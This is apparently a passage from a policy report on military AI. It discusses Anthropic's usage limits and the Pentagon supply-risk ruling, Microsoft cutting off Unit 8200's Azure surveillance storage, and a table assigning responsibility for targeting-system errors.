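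The limit on autonomous warfare is mainly a claim about reliability, so testers can check it, and it should lapse once a model performs well enough. The limit on surveillance is mostly a claim about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and it would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. A builder has special expertise on reliability but no more standing than anyone else to decide what governments may do, although it is free to refuse the work.

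The government's freedom to choose another supplier answers most of the worry about a corporate veto when adequate alternatives exist, as they did here. That answer would be weaker if only one company supplied an adequate model. Excluding a supplier from the government's own systems goes further than choosing a competitor, because it affects contractors who had been content with the supplier's terms. The majority accepted this as a clean break that saved the Pentagon from examining every contractor's use of Claude.

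Henderson warned that the next supplier will face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues something similar in its request for a rehearing. Suppliers may respond by signing "all lawful uses" terms and putting their doubts in a written warning, which would also help them under the *Boyle* rule. The military would then have to decide for itself whether to act on the warning.

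### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

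Microsoft learned from journalists that a military unit was using its cloud for surveillance. It said that its review had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's content. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude either, so companies may depend on leaks to enforce their terms of use. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first report, so Microsoft could stop taking part in the surveillance but could not end it.

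Microsoft had more control than Anthropic because it provided cloud storage, which meant it ran the computers and could disable an account. That power protects civilians only if the supplier uses it well, since a supplier could also cut off a hospital's supply planning or an air-defence unit during an attack. Governments have good reason to ask for notice periods and copies of their own data, and neither would require a company to keep supporting a use it considers wrong.

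### Who can foresee, prevent and correct each error

The table shows who is best placed to act, judging from the cases in this and earlier sections. It does not show who is legally liable, and armed forces differ in how they divide the jobs.

| Error | Who can foresee it | Who can prevent harm | Who can correct the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record of a building is out of date | The agency that owns the database | Analysts who check a recent, independent source before the strike | The database agency, once users report the error |
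| The system looks for the wrong thing, such as anyone linked to an armed group | Commanders, lawyers and builders who write the specification | Officers who approve the specification | Builders, on the commander's instructions |
| The threshold lets too many wrong names through | Data scientists who measure errors at each setting | The commander who sets the threshold | The same commander, using new test results |
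| The model loses accuracy in new conditions | Builders who know the training data; operators who know the terrain | Data teams that test samples; commanders who switch the model off | Builders who retrain it, and testers who approve the new version |
| A display hides or confuses information | Designers, if they watch operators work | Procurement officials who arrange early trials | Builders, if the contract pays for changes |
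| A reviewer accepts wrong output | Trainers, and commanders who set the workload | The reviewer, given time, independent information, skill and authority to refuse | Commanders who change staffing, training or procedure |
| The target is military but a strike would harm too many civilians | Civilian-harm specialists and lawyers | The commander who approves or cancels the strike | Commanders and political leaders who set the rules |
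| A supplier withdraws or refuses a use | The supplier and procurement officials, when they negotiate | Both, by agreeing on permitted uses and notice periods | Procurement officials who keep the data and a second supplier |
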